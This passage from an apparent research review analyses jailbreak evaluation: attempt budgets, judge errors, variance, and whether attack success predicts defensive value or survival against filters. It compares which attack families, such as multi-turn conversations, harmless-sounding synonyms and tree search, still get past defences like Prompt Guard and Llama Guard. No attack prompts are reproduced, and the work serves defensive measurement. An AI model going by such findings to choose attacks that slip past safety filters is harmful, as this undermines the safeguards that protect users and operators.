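
where k is the number of extra calls and N is the maximum allowed. With this discount, iterative refinement and a one-shot persuasion prompt swap places on two of three models. On Mistral-7B, refinement drops from 31% to 24.8%, and persuasion stays at 25%. Refinement loses exactly a fifth of its score on every model, because each of its successes counts as having used the whole budget. The swap on Mistral-7B therefore depends on the weight of 0.2, which the paper sets without deriving it. Any weight below about 0.19 would have kept the original order. The extra calls are worth reporting, but a single adjusted rate mostly moves the argument to the choice of weight.

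Nguyen and colleagues produced a much larger reversal by changing the number of tries two attacks got on Vicuna. In the first comparison, a nested-fiction attack got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while a rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. They then gave the fiction attack five answers per request and cut rewriting to one search, still of up to five rounds. Fiction rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, turning rewriting's 32-point lead into a 50-point deficit. Because rewriting also lost starting points, the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the number of tries alone.

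The fiction attack's rise also fits the earlier point about uneven requests. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each try, about 85% would have succeeded within five tries. Only 66% did, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

### Judges that make mistakes

A judge can err by missing real successes or by passing failures. Write TPR for the share of real successes that it recognises, FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, and a for the true success rate with one try per request. The rate that it will report on average is

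expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and a judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. The expected measured rates are 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. Those figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The second system looks less safe because the judge labels more of its answers as successes, even though the judge is equally accurate on both.

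The same thing can happen with two attacks. If a judge has the same error rates on every attack, the formula is a straight line that rises with a (as long as TPR is larger than FPR), so mistakes bring the rates closer together but don't change their expected order. The expected order can change only if error rates differ between attacks, and there are good reasons to expect that they do. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that optimised suffixes full of gibberish may produce confused answers, which common judges tend to misclassify as compliance. They also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave the same attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% and 36%.

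*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tested six judges against human labels on two datasets, using the same underlying language model for five of the judges. JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and grades the answer to each, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of answers, and counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. Each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, but JADES also did best on the other team's dataset, so its lead probably isn't just due to being tested on its own team's data.

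The prompt-based judge from JailbreakBench did less well. The second dataset has 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and 73 are successes according to the human labels. The published accuracy and precision imply that this judge correctly passed about 55 of the 73 and wrongly passed about 30 of the other 257. Its reported success rate would have been 26%, which is close to the human rate of 22% only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If an attack always failed, the same error rates would produce a reported success rate of about 12%.

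Judge errors also build up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failures, independently each time, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. JADES passed 5.8% of failures on the first dataset, and at that rate the attack would appear to succeed on 26% of requests after only five tries. The real effect is probably smaller, since most failed tries are plain refusals that a good judge recognises easily, and a judge's mistakes on the same request tend to be similar. Still, a bad judge inflates the success rate more when an attack has many tries than when it has one, so budget and judge can't be checked separately.

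### Three judges, one set of attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results with the three kinds of judge described above. These are the average success rates over the three models, with ranks in brackets:

| Attack | Keyword judge | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource translation | 96.0% (1) | 62.7% (1) | 2.7% (8) |
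| Iterative refinement | 91.3% (2) | 46.0% (2) | 20.7% (6) |
| Rewriting | 88.0% (3) | 15.3% (4) | 22.7% (5) |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% (4=) | 0.0% (8) | 37.3% (2) |
| Optimised suffix | 66.0% (4=) | 21.3% (3) | 26.7% (4) |
| Genetic search | 63.3% (6) | 6.7% (5=) | 36.7% (3) |
| Persuasion | 62.0% (7) | 6.7% (5=) | 52.7% (1) |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% (8) | 1.3% (7) | 15.3% (7) |

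Translation ranks first under two judges and last under the third. On Vicuna, the researchers read the final answers that had gone to the classifier and found that 31 of the 50 were only translations of the request back into English. The keyword judge counts such an answer as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, even though it does nothing harmful.

The paper doesn't report rank correlations between the judges, but its figures are enough to calculate them. Spearman's rho is about −0.46 between the keyword judge and the rubric judge, and about −0.55 between the classifier and the rubric judge. The keyword judge and the classifier agree fairly well, at 0.77. A good part of the disagreement comes from translation, and without it the two negative correlations become −0.18 and −0.32. With only eight attacks, none of the negative values is statistically distinguishable from zero.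 But three measurements of the same quantity should have strong positive correlations, and two of these three pairs don't.

Weaknesses in the experiment probably exaggerate the problem. All three models are small. The attacks were allowed anywhere from one to 25 answers per request. When an attack produced several answers, the three judges chose among them in different ways, and the researchers say their records don't fully show which answers each judge received. They ran the experiment only once and had no human labels to check the rubric judge against.

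The rubric judge is also not independent of the attacks, because the model it runs on, Qwen3-30B, wrote the persuasion prompts and helped steer iterative refinement. Persuasion ranked first under this judge, with 50 out of 50 on Vicuna. That result could be real, but it could also come from the judge's bias toward attacks that its own model wrote.

Keyword matching is the crudest method in use, and two of the better judges in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* would very likely show more agreement than −0.46. The table is best read as a warning about how wrong an unchecked judge can be, not as an estimate of typical disagreement.

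### The same test, run again

Repeating a test with the same setup changes the results much less. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each of their configurations with ten random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices). The 95% intervals for the average success rates extended at most three percentage points either side, and often less. Their attacks' success rates were far enough apart that noise this small would rarely change the ranking.

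Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) also studied randomness in the judge. They tested four attacks on five models and counted a jailbreak only if the judge returned the verdict "harmful" ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict, and one attack fell from 96% to 80%. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, the drop disappeared.

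They conclude that absolute success rates from a single verdict are too high, but that the rankings hold, because the attacks stayed in the same order throughout. This is the best evidence for ranking attacks by success rate, but it is limited. There were few attacks, the judges were two sizes of the same model, and some tests used only ten requests, so one changed verdict moved the rate by ten percentage points. In the least stable configuration, the rate varied by 50 points between seeds.

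Small tests can be very misleading. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compared two versions of an automated search for security problems in AI agents, using five seeds for each. One version found an average of 4.6 problems per seed and the other found 1.8. But 16 of the better version's 23 findings came from a single seed, and its other four seeds averaged 1.75. A test using only that one seed would have made this version look decisively better.

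A category of attacks adds another choice, because it contains many variants. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two measures for this. One is

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate,

which is 0 if all variants work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of them works. The other is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks. Suppose that five variants of an attack succeed on 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0% of requests. The mean is 20% and the first measure is 0.67. A paper could reasonably report 60% or 20% for this category, or something above 60% if the variants break different requests. The single rates that Zhou and colleagues give their categories therefore depend partly on how they combined the variants.

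### What unreliable measurements do to a correlation

Random error in either measure weakens the observed correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. In Spearman's correction, used above, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the correlation it would have with a repeat of itself. For example, if the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √0.42 = 0.32. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and it is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

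With the same made-up reliabilities, a perfect correlation would show up as 0.65, which is inside the interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.75 for ten attacks. So if the measurements by Zhou and colleagues were this noisy, their experiment couldn't rule out a perfect correlation between true success and true defensive value.

Correcting for noise in both measures would raise the correlation from 0.215 to about 0.33, but that overstates how useful success rates are to a defender, who has to pick attacks by measured rates, errors included. To estimate how well measured rates predict true defensive value, the correlation should be corrected only for noise in the value measurement. With a reliability of 0.6 for value, this raises it to 0.28, which is still weak.

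Attenuation accounts only for random error. A judge that always passes translated answers makes a systematic error, which averaging over more runs won't correct. The success rate for one try is also a different quantity from the rate for 100 tries, not a noisy version of it. Differences like these can raise or lower a correlation. The first success ranking of the ten categories has a correlation of 0.215 with defensive value. If a second ranking, made with another budget, had a correlation of 0.67 with the first, its own correlation with defensive value could mathematically be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.87. The extremes are unlikely, but 0.215 alone gives little indication of where in that range the correlation would fall.

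Parts of the ranking by Zhou and colleagues are more reliable than this suggests. Optimised suffixes came first with a 62% success rate, ahead of refusal suppression at 27%. Assuming the 27% is right, the judge would have had to count nearly half of the failed suffix answers as successes to produce the whole gap. A keyword judge might make that many errors, but a good modern judge would not.

The bottom of the ranking is less stable. Role-play scored zero, but it could still have a small chance of success on each try. An attack with a 1% chance per try on every request would succeed on about 18% of requests if it had 20 tries at each, so role-play might have scored well above zero with more tries.

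## Why might an attack that fails still help a defender?

Role-play never got a harmful answer out of undefended Llama-3-8B, but examples of refused role-play prompts made the second-best defence in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. Examples using optimised suffixes, the most successful attack, ranked seventh. Noise may explain part of this pattern. If the pattern is real, the role-play examples must be helping the model resist other attacks, and there are several possible explanations for how.

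### Where the value has to come from

Suppose that a test set mixes several kinds of attack. Write w(b) for the share of test prompts that come from attack b, s(b) for its undefended success rate, and t(a, b) for the fraction of b's successes that a defence built from attack a prevents. The defence then lowers the overall success rate by

the sum, over every attack b in the test, of w(b) × s(b) × t(a, b).

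The success rate of attack a affects only the term where b is a. If the ten categories appear equally often, that term is at most 0.062 for optimised suffixes and zero for role-play. If protection never carried over from one attack to another, all the other terms would be zero, and ranking attacks by value would give mostly the same order as ranking them by success.

It's hard to tell how much role-play helped, because Zhou and colleagues don't publish the undefended model's score in this setting. They say only that the score is "based on" the reduction in attack success, which could mean at least two things. We can compare these by assuming that the test contains the ten categories in equal numbers, with the same undefended success rates as in the first ranking.

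If 0.890 is the share of test prompts that the defended model resisted, undefended Llama would already have scored between about 0.78 and 0.90, and the role-play defence may have helped very little. If 0.890 is instead the fraction of successful attacks that the defence prevented, the defence helped a lot. In that case, optimised suffixes would account for at least 28% of the original successes, so the role-play examples must also have stopped more than half of the successful suffixes. Knowing the undefended score would show which reading is right.

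### Four possible explanations

The most appealing explanation is that the model learns a general rule from the examples. A refused role-play prompt pairs a disguised harmful request with a refusal. The model might learn from this to refuse harmful requests however they are disguised, whether or not this particular disguise would have worked. If so, role-play examples should protect against many kinds of attack, and do so better than refusals of plain harmful requests, which contain no disguise.

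Readability could also matter. A role-play prompt is ordinary prose, while a typical optimised suffix is a string of odd tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Refused examples full of gibberish might mostly teach the model to refuse gibberish. The suffix category in Zhou and colleagues allows a fairly clean test of this, because it pools three methods, one of which its developers describe as producing interpretable output. If readability matters, examples from that method should defend better than examples from the other two.

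Another possibility is that Llama's safety training already covers role-play but not similar attacks. The held-out tests may include some of these that still work, such as style transfer, and the role-play examples would help against them. If so, role-play would lose most of its value to the defender if the testers removed similar attacks from the test set.

Finally, any example of refusal may help, whatever the attack, because a few refusals at the top of the prompt might make the model more likely to refuse. This would also explain why the top seven categories scored within 0.058 of each other.

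| Explanation | Which attacks the defence should stop | Defence built from plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Many kinds, for any disguised example | Clearly worse than role-play |
| Readable text | Many kinds for readable examples, mostly suffixes for suffix examples | About as good as role-play |
| Related tests | Mainly attacks that resemble the examples | Worse than role-play on role-play's relatives |
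| Any refusal | Many kinds, for every type of example | As good as role-play |

Two experiments would mostly separate these possibilities: breaking down protection by test category, and testing a control defence built from the same harmful requests without the attacks. Zhou and colleagues report neither, though both look easy to do. The breakdown only requires sorting results that the team must already have, and the control requires building just one more defence.

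### What plain refusals can do

The original in-context defence by Wei and colleagues is close to the missing control, because its examples were refusals of plain requests. On Llama 2, two such examples cut the success rate of suffixes developed on other models from 21% to 0%, and the success rate of iterative refinement from 26% to 2%. On Qwen, the rates fell from 35% to 21% and from 43% to 12%. Plain refusals thus protected Qwen better against refinement, whereas they had protected Vicuna better against suffixes. Wei and colleagues didn't test a defence built from attack prompts, so their results don't show whether role-play examples would have worked better.

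Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) do make that comparison in *AttentionSwitch*, with a different kind of defence. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns to turn some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, up or down while the model reads a prompt. For each of five models, they trained three versions of the defence that differed only in their 15 harmful examples, which were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, or optimised suffixes. Every version also trained on 15 harmless prompts. They tested the defence on 235 new prompts for each of nine kinds of attack, counting plain requests as one, and used a classifier to decide which answers were refusals.

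These are the average percentages refused, calculated from the paper's results for the five models:

| Training examples | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes | Iterative refinement | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| Plain requests | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 96.4 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
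| Optimised suffixes | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |

Training on plain requests was enough to prevent most of the failures. Without this training, the five models together failed to refuse about 3,045 of 10,575 test prompts. Training on plain requests reduced that to 377, a drop of 88%. Training on suffixes reduced it to 298, and training on human-written jailbreaks, the most effective choice, reduced it to 178, a drop of 94%.

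This is good evidence that any refusal helps, but the choice of attack still seems to matter. Training on human-written jailbreaks left fewer than half as many failures as training on plain requests, a difference that would matter to anyone running a large service. A small part of this advantage may come from the models refusing more in general. They answered 97.0% of ordinary harmless prompts normally after training on the jailbreaks, compared with 98.5% after training on plain requests. Training noise is probably a minor factor, because when Obidov and colleagues repeated their main version of the defence with three random seeds, the average refusal rate was within 0.2 points of the original run.

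Some evidence suggests that readability matters too. Training on human-written jailbreaks protected against suffixes almost as well as training on suffixes did (97.5% compared with 98.1%). The gap was larger on human-written jailbreaks, where training on suffixes reached 93.7% and training on the jailbreaks themselves reached 98.9%. Against both human-written jailbreaks and iterative refinement, training on suffixes worked slightly less well than training on plain requests. The suffixes seem to have taught the models little beyond how to handle odd tokens. But human-written jailbreaks also differ from suffixes in other ways, such as containing explicit arguments for compliance, so readability may not fully explain the results.

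It's unclear how far this applies to the original puzzle. Adjusting attention heads by training differs from putting examples in a prompt, and the human-written jailbreaks weren't restricted to role-play. But if plain requests did as well as role-play under in-context defence, role-play's second place would need no special explanation.

### How far protection spreads from a single attack

The suffix-only adversarial training by Mazeika and colleagues, from 2024, protected very unevenly against other attacks. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, a chat model that started from the same base model and skipped the adversarial training:

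| Test attack | Success on Zephyr 7B | Success after suffix training | Fraction prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| Direct request, no attack | about 66% | 14.2% | 78% |
| Persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% |
| Iterative refinement | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| Tree search by a second model | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

Training may have made human-written jailbreaks less successful just by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, which Zephyr mostly didn't do. On Zephyr, these jailbreaks worked no better than asking directly, and training reduced the success of both by almost the same fraction. So the result probably doesn't show that resistance to gibberish attacks carried over to prose.

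The bottom three attacks all reword the request, often until its purpose is hard to recognise. A suffix or a jailbreak template usually leaves the harmful request in plain view. A model that has learned to refuse whenever it recognises a harmful request would resist suffixes and templates but still miss a well-disguised request. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain why protection is so uneven. It would also limit the general rule that a model might learn from refused examples.

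Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern a year later, although with better protection, in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. They also trained only on optimised suffixes. With 20-token suffixes in training, the success rate of a nested-fiction attack fell from 76% to 0% on Vicuna-7B and from 89% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B. The success rate of iterative refinement fell from 84% to 42% on Vicuna and from 71% to 25% on Qwen. Training on longer suffixes didn't help further against refinement, which suggests that the remaining weakness has little to do with suffixes.

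The nested-fiction result counts against the strongest version of the readability explanation, because training on strings of odd tokens eliminated a readable attack quite close to role-play. But Fu and colleagues did not train a control model on plain requests, so ordinary refusal training might have eliminated the attack just as well.

Their main question was how long the training suffixes need to be. Longer suffixes tend to make stronger attacks, so a defender who went by success rate would train on long ones. For a simplified model (a one-layer linear transformer solving regression problems), they proved a bound on the error under attack that grows with

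√(suffix length in the attack) / (suffix length in training).

By this measure, defending against suffixes of length M requires training on suffixes whose length is proportional to √M. On five real models, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. Training Vicuna-7B took about 14 hours with 20-token suffixes, compared with 20 hours with 50-token suffixes. Within this one family of attacks, then, training against a weaker attack can make a model more resistant to a stronger one.

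A defence can protect well against other attacks in the same family if it has enough similar examples to learn from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defences one successful example of each of six attack strategies, then had another language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy. Their best defence was a filter on incoming prompts, fine-tuned on the imitations and harmless queries. It lowered the success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same type and by 93.6% on unseen variants, such as a different encoding or fictional frame. They set the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate on harmless queries the same as before, so a general increase in refusals can't explain much of the improvement.

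These were variants of strategies that the defence had already seen, so the 93.6% is not evidence of protection against new families. Another defence in the comparison learned text patterns to block from the same examples and imitations. It cut the success of attacks of the same type more than fifteenfold but held up much worse on the variants. How far protection spreads depends on both the example and what the defence can learn from it. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper on defences that shift a model's internal activations towards refusal, likewise reports that existing versions fail on unseen attacks because they depend on a fixed, limited training set.

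For suffix training against iterative refinement, t(a, b) was 0.18 for Mazeika and colleagues and 0.50 to 0.65 for Fu and colleagues. The averages from Obidov and colleagues imply about 0.85, which is higher partly because their test was easier. They prepared the refinement prompts in advance instead of letting the attack respond to the defended model. Even allowing for that, the results differ too much for one number to describe how well suffix training protects against refinement.

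### When a successful attack should be the best teacher

An attack that never succeeds may be poor material for adversarial training because it gives the model little push to change. A standard method trains the model to minimise −ln p, where p is the probability that it gives the safe answer to an attack prompt. If we treat the safe answer as a single choice, the strength of the push towards it is proportional to 1 − p. A prompt that the model already refuses 99% of the time therefore gives one-fiftieth of the push of a prompt that it refuses half the time. In-context defences don't involve this training step, so this limitation doesn't apply to them.

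Vicuna-13B is an exception to the argument above. Before any defence, it refused 234 of the 235 plain harmful requests in the tests by Obidov and colleagues. By that argument, training on 15 more requests of that kind should have achieved almost nothing. Instead, the overall refusal rate rose from 77.8% to 98.8%, and refusals under iterative refinement rose from 47% to 99%. Over-refusal rose only slightly, from 10.8% to 12.0%.

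This may be the closest parallel to the role-play result, and it occurred in a defence that learns by training. The likely flaw in the argument is the assumption that a refusal is a single choice. A refusal is a passage of text, and a model that almost always refuses may still give a fairly low probability to any particular wording. Training can still raise that probability, and the increase can carry over to prompts that the model was less likely to refuse.

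Still, success rate was a good guide in this experiment. On four of the five models, the three kinds of training example ranked the same by undefended success as by the strength of the resulting defence: human-written jailbreaks, then suffixes, then plain requests. On the fifth, OpenChat-3.5, suffixes succeeded most often, at 65%, but produced the weakest defence by a very small margin. A defender who picked the most successful attack would have made the best choice on four models and lost about one percentage point on the fifth. However, three kinds of example are too few to establish a general relation, and most of the differences in defence were no more than a few points.

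Success should matter most when protection doesn't spread to other attacks and the defender expects to meet the same attack again. Every term in the formula except the attack's own is then close to zero, and the most damaging attacks are the ones worth training on. Peng and colleagues designed their method for this situation, where a company spots a new jailbreak in use and wants to block it and its variants quickly. They skipped any strategy that never succeeded on a given model, which is sensible for that purpose but would have excluded role-play on Llama-3-8B.

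The choice of training examples should matter more for models that already refuse most attacks. Once a model has learned all it can from plain refusals, the attacks that still get through are the main source of new information. The results for Llama-3.1-8B offer some support for this. Training on plain requests left 27 failures out of 2,115, while training on human-written jailbreaks, the more successful attack, left one. The difference is only about 1.2 percentage points, but it accounts for nearly all of the remaining failures.

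Refusal suppression, which ranks second for success and first for value, is the published case of an attack that is high in both. Its own success rate can't explain much of its value. It succeeds 27% of the time and makes up a tenth of the test prompts, so blocking it completely would lower the overall success rate by only 0.027, compared with 0.062 for blocking suffixes.

A more plausible reason is that refusal suppression resembles many of the other attacks on the list. Affirmative prefixes and the JSON format also work by making a refusal less likely to begin, and one of the three methods in the suffix category searches specifically for text that suppresses refusals. An example of a model refusing despite being told not to could help defend against all of these. If so, a breakdown by test category should show that refusal suppression examples protect best against these attacks and less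 well against Base64 or low-resource languages, which hide the request instead.

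## Does success against an undefended model carry over to a defended one?

Most defenders run a filter or a standing safety reminder that somebody else designed, rather than building a new defence from every attack they read about. They want to know which attacks still get through, so the measure they need is residual success, the attack success rate with a defence in place.

A tester measures residual success by running every attack against the same defence, and defensive value by building a separate defence from each attack. An attack can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Role-play, for example, might provide excellent examples for training a model to refuse, yet never get past a filter.

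If s is an attack's undefended success rate and d is the fraction of its successes that the defence prevents, then

residual success = s × (1 − d).

A defence can change the order of attacks' success rates only if it stops a larger share of some attacks' successes than of others'. If it stopped the same share for every attack, all the rates would fall in proportion and their order would stay the same.

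### Sixteen attacks, eight defences

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models, with and without eight defences. One defence adds a safety reminder to the prompt, one blocks improbable text, and the other six use a trained model to screen for harmful or suspicious content. As noted earlier, many of the 160 requests get answers without any jailbreak, so the absolute success rates are probably too high.

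These are the average success rates for the 16 attacks that have both figures, with ranks in brackets:

| Attack | Uses a known human-written jailbreak | No added defence | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with random search | Yes | 87% (1) | 0% (13) |
| Genetic search | Yes | 70% (2) | 0% (13) |
| Tree search by a second model | No | 65% (3) | 19% (2) |
| Iterative refinement by a second model | No | 64% (4) | 16% (4) |
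| Harmless-sounding synonyms | No | 63% (5) | 36% (1) |
| Popular persona prompt, first | Yes | 62% (6) | 0% (13) |
| Mutation of templates | Yes | 58% (7) | 0% (13) |
| Optimised suffix | No | 57% (8) | 2% (8.5) |
| Trained prompt writer, with templates | Yes | 56% (9) | 0% (13) |
| Gradient-guided natural text | No | 45% (10) | 17% (3) |
| Popular persona prompt, second | Yes | 43% (11.5) | 0% (13) |
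| Popular persona prompt, third | Yes | 43% (11.5) | 0% (13) |
| Trained prompt writer, no templates | No | 34% (13) | 4% (6.5) |
| Low-resource language | No | 30% (14) | 4% (6.5) |
| Base64 with style and prefix instructions | No | 28% (15) | 6% (5) |
| Base64 alone | No | 16% (16) | 2% (8.5) |

Chu and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, but the table is enough to calculate one. With ties, rho is the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Subtract the average rank, 8.5, from every rank, multiply the two results for each attack, and add up the products. The total is −20.5. The squared deviations add up to 339.5 in the first column and 311 in the second, so

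rho = −20.5 / √(339.5 × 311) = −0.06.

An attack's rank without defences therefore barely predicts its rank with all eight defences on. The 95% interval, calculated as for the ten categories, runs from about −0.54 to 0.45. The comparison is imperfect because four attacks need access to a model's internals and ran on only five of the nine models.

Most of the result comes from the seven attacks that, as the table's second column shows, are well-known human-written jailbreaks or start from them. Without a defence, these succeed 60% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the other nine. With all eight defences on, they never succeed. Chu and colleagues think this is because the seven attacks' prompts come from a small set of originals and look alike, which makes them easy to detect. Among the other nine attacks, rho is 0.64, so undefended success may still help predict defended success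 when a filter can't easily detect the attack, though nine attacks are too few to be sure.

An attack's family does not fully predict how well it works against a defended model. Chu and colleagues class four of the attacks as feedback-based because they use signals such as gradients or jailbreak scores to revise each prompt. Three of these, including iterative refinement and tree search, kept a success rate above 15%. The fourth, optimised suffixes, fell to 2%, and the filter for improbable text alone cut it to 9%. The attack that held up best, using harmless-sounding synonyms, belongs to the obfuscation family, but the success rates of the other attacks in that family fell to nearly zero.

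Chu and colleagues advise researchers to give lower priority to heuristic attacks, such as random search, genetic search and template mutation, and to concentrate on attacks that need no human-written starting point. That seems reasonable for a company that already runs a good prompt filter, but it is poor advice for someone running an open-weight model without one, since the two most successful attacks on the list are heuristic. Attackers who adapt to a defence also succeed more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest, so a residual rate of 0% in a test does not guarantee that the defence will stop them.

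Running all eight defences together may also require more computation and make the model less useful. Chu and colleagues measure how many attack prompts get through and how many succeed, but not how many harmless requests the defences block. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models and found that defences typically cut attack success by a third to a half. Some defences increased the amount of text processed by a factor of up to five or lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%.

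### The order depends on the defence

Chu and colleagues also tested each defence separately. The correlations in this table come from the same calculation as above:

| Defence | Average success of the 16 attacks | Rho with undefended success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 1 |
| Moderation (content classifier) | 50% | 0.99 |
| Filter for improbable text | 47% | 0.90 |
| Safety reminder | 45% | 0.99 |
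| Llama Guard | 34% | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 32% | 0.88 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.59 |
| Erase (checks the prompt with parts removed) | 21% | 0.12 |
| Prompt Guard (jailbreak detector) | 20% | −0.04 |
| All eight | 7% | −0.06 |

The high correlations at the top are unsurprising, because a defence that does very little can't change the order of the attacks much. Three defences have similar average attack success rates, from 20% to 22%, but the undefended ranking is a fair guide under Llama Guard 3 and useless under Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard stopped almost every attack that relies on known jailbreaks, but only reduced the success rate of tree search from 65% to 59%. A defender would need the results for each attack to see this difference, because the average doesn't show it.

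Researchers who test defences often choose attacks by their success against undefended models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sorted 19 attacks into groups of similar ones and kept five that did well without a defence. They dropped persona prompts because these did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Choosing within groups helps by preserving some variety. A tester who took the top five attacks by undefended success from Chu and colleagues' list would get two that all eight defences stop completely. The tester would also miss gradient-guided natural text, which ranks tenth without a defence and third with all eight.

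Luo and Han score a defence by its average percentage reduction in each attack's success rate. This percentage can't be calculated for an attack that never succeeds against the undefended model, such as role-play on Llama-3-8B, because it would mean dividing by zero.

An attack's success rate against a defended model can also understate the remaining risk if only one version of the attack was tested. According to *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a defender who patches against the version with the headline rate may leave requests exposed to other versions of the same attack.

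### Newer attacks

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review that also runs its own experiments, tested 13 attacks on ten models and five defences on two of them. They report the fraction of successes that each defence prevents, so the formula at the start of this section gives the residual rates. On Llama-3-8B, the two leading attacks did very differently:

| Defence | Template with random search (97% undefended) | Conversation over several turns (68% undefended) | Rho, all 13 attacks |
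|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | 4% | 26% | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard | 0% | 33% | 0.31 |
| Filter that reads the model's hidden states | 0% | 37% | 0.33 |
| Second model that rewrites answers | 1% | 67% | 0.41 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 10% | 51% | 0.81 |

The success rate of template with random search, which came first in Chu and colleagues' undefended ranking, again fell sharply here under defences. The multi-turn attack had the highest success rate under four of the five defences.

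The correlations are all positive, which is more favourable to undefended success rates than the −0.06 above. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the one attack that collapsed. Leaving it out raises rho from 0.31 to 0.63 under Llama Guard and from 0.41 to 0.79 under answer rewriting. With only 13 attacks, the three lower correlations in the table are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and they all come from one small model. The same defence can have quite a different effect on another model. The safety reminder prevented 96% of the leading attack's successes on Llama and 16% on Mistral-7B.

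An attack can also stay in first place when a filter is added. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in an earlier review also called *SoK*, compared nine attacks on Llama-3-8B behind a range of filters. The most successful attack without a filter, another multi-turn method, worked 91% of the time, and it worked 92% of the time behind the filter that reduced average success the most. The runner-up, template mutation, fell from 49% to 1%. Across all nine attacks, this filter reduced average success from 24% to 13.5%, and the multi-turn attack accounts for about three-quarters of what was left. Rho between the rankings with and without this filter works out at 0.58.

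The multi-turn attacks were among the strongest both before and after defences were added. Xu and colleagues suggest that safety training relies mostly on short, single exchanges, so models are less prepared for long conversations. That could explain the high success rates against undefended models. Filters that check one message at a time would have a similar weakness, which may be why these attacks also get past them.

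### More measures than one

Xu and colleagues argue that the field relies too heavily on attack success rate, which was the only measure of attacks in 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they reviewed. They propose seven measures, including how well an attack transfers between models, how much it costs and how consistently it works.

One of these measures shows how far an attack's success is concentrated on a few models. If pᵢ is model i's share of the attack's total success across all models, the index is

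p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

For ten models, the score ranges from 0.1, if the attack works equally well on all of them, to 1, if it works on only one. Template with random search scores 0.16, about what an attack would score if it worked equally well on six models and never on the other four. It actually succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four, so its average of 58% is far from its success rate on any of them. A defender who runs one of the four resistant models can largely ignore this attack, at least in the form tested.

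Token use varies even more. On Llama-3-8B, this attack used about 444,000 tokens per goal, while disguising the request as a coding task used fewer than 900 and still succeeded 57.5% of the time.

Extra measures can also mislead. Xu and colleagues define stability as the standard deviation of an attack's success rates, with lower values counting as more stable. An attack that always fails therefore gets the same perfect score as one that always works. Random perturbation, which succeeded 11% of the time on Llama-3-8B, scores as much more stable than the rewriting attack, which succeeded 66% of the time. Their case against relying on a single number is convincing, but stability is hard to interpret without the success rate.

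### When successful attacks look less harmful

Some filters use a model's internal activity to score how harmful a prompt is before the model writes anything. Developers usually validate this score by checking that it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether it also identifies which jailbreaks succeed.

The researchers made a plain and a jailbroken version of each of the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench, using five families of jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5 of the plain harmful requests and 27 of the jailbroken ones. They then compared the harmfulness scores of these 27 successful attacks with those of the 73 that failed.

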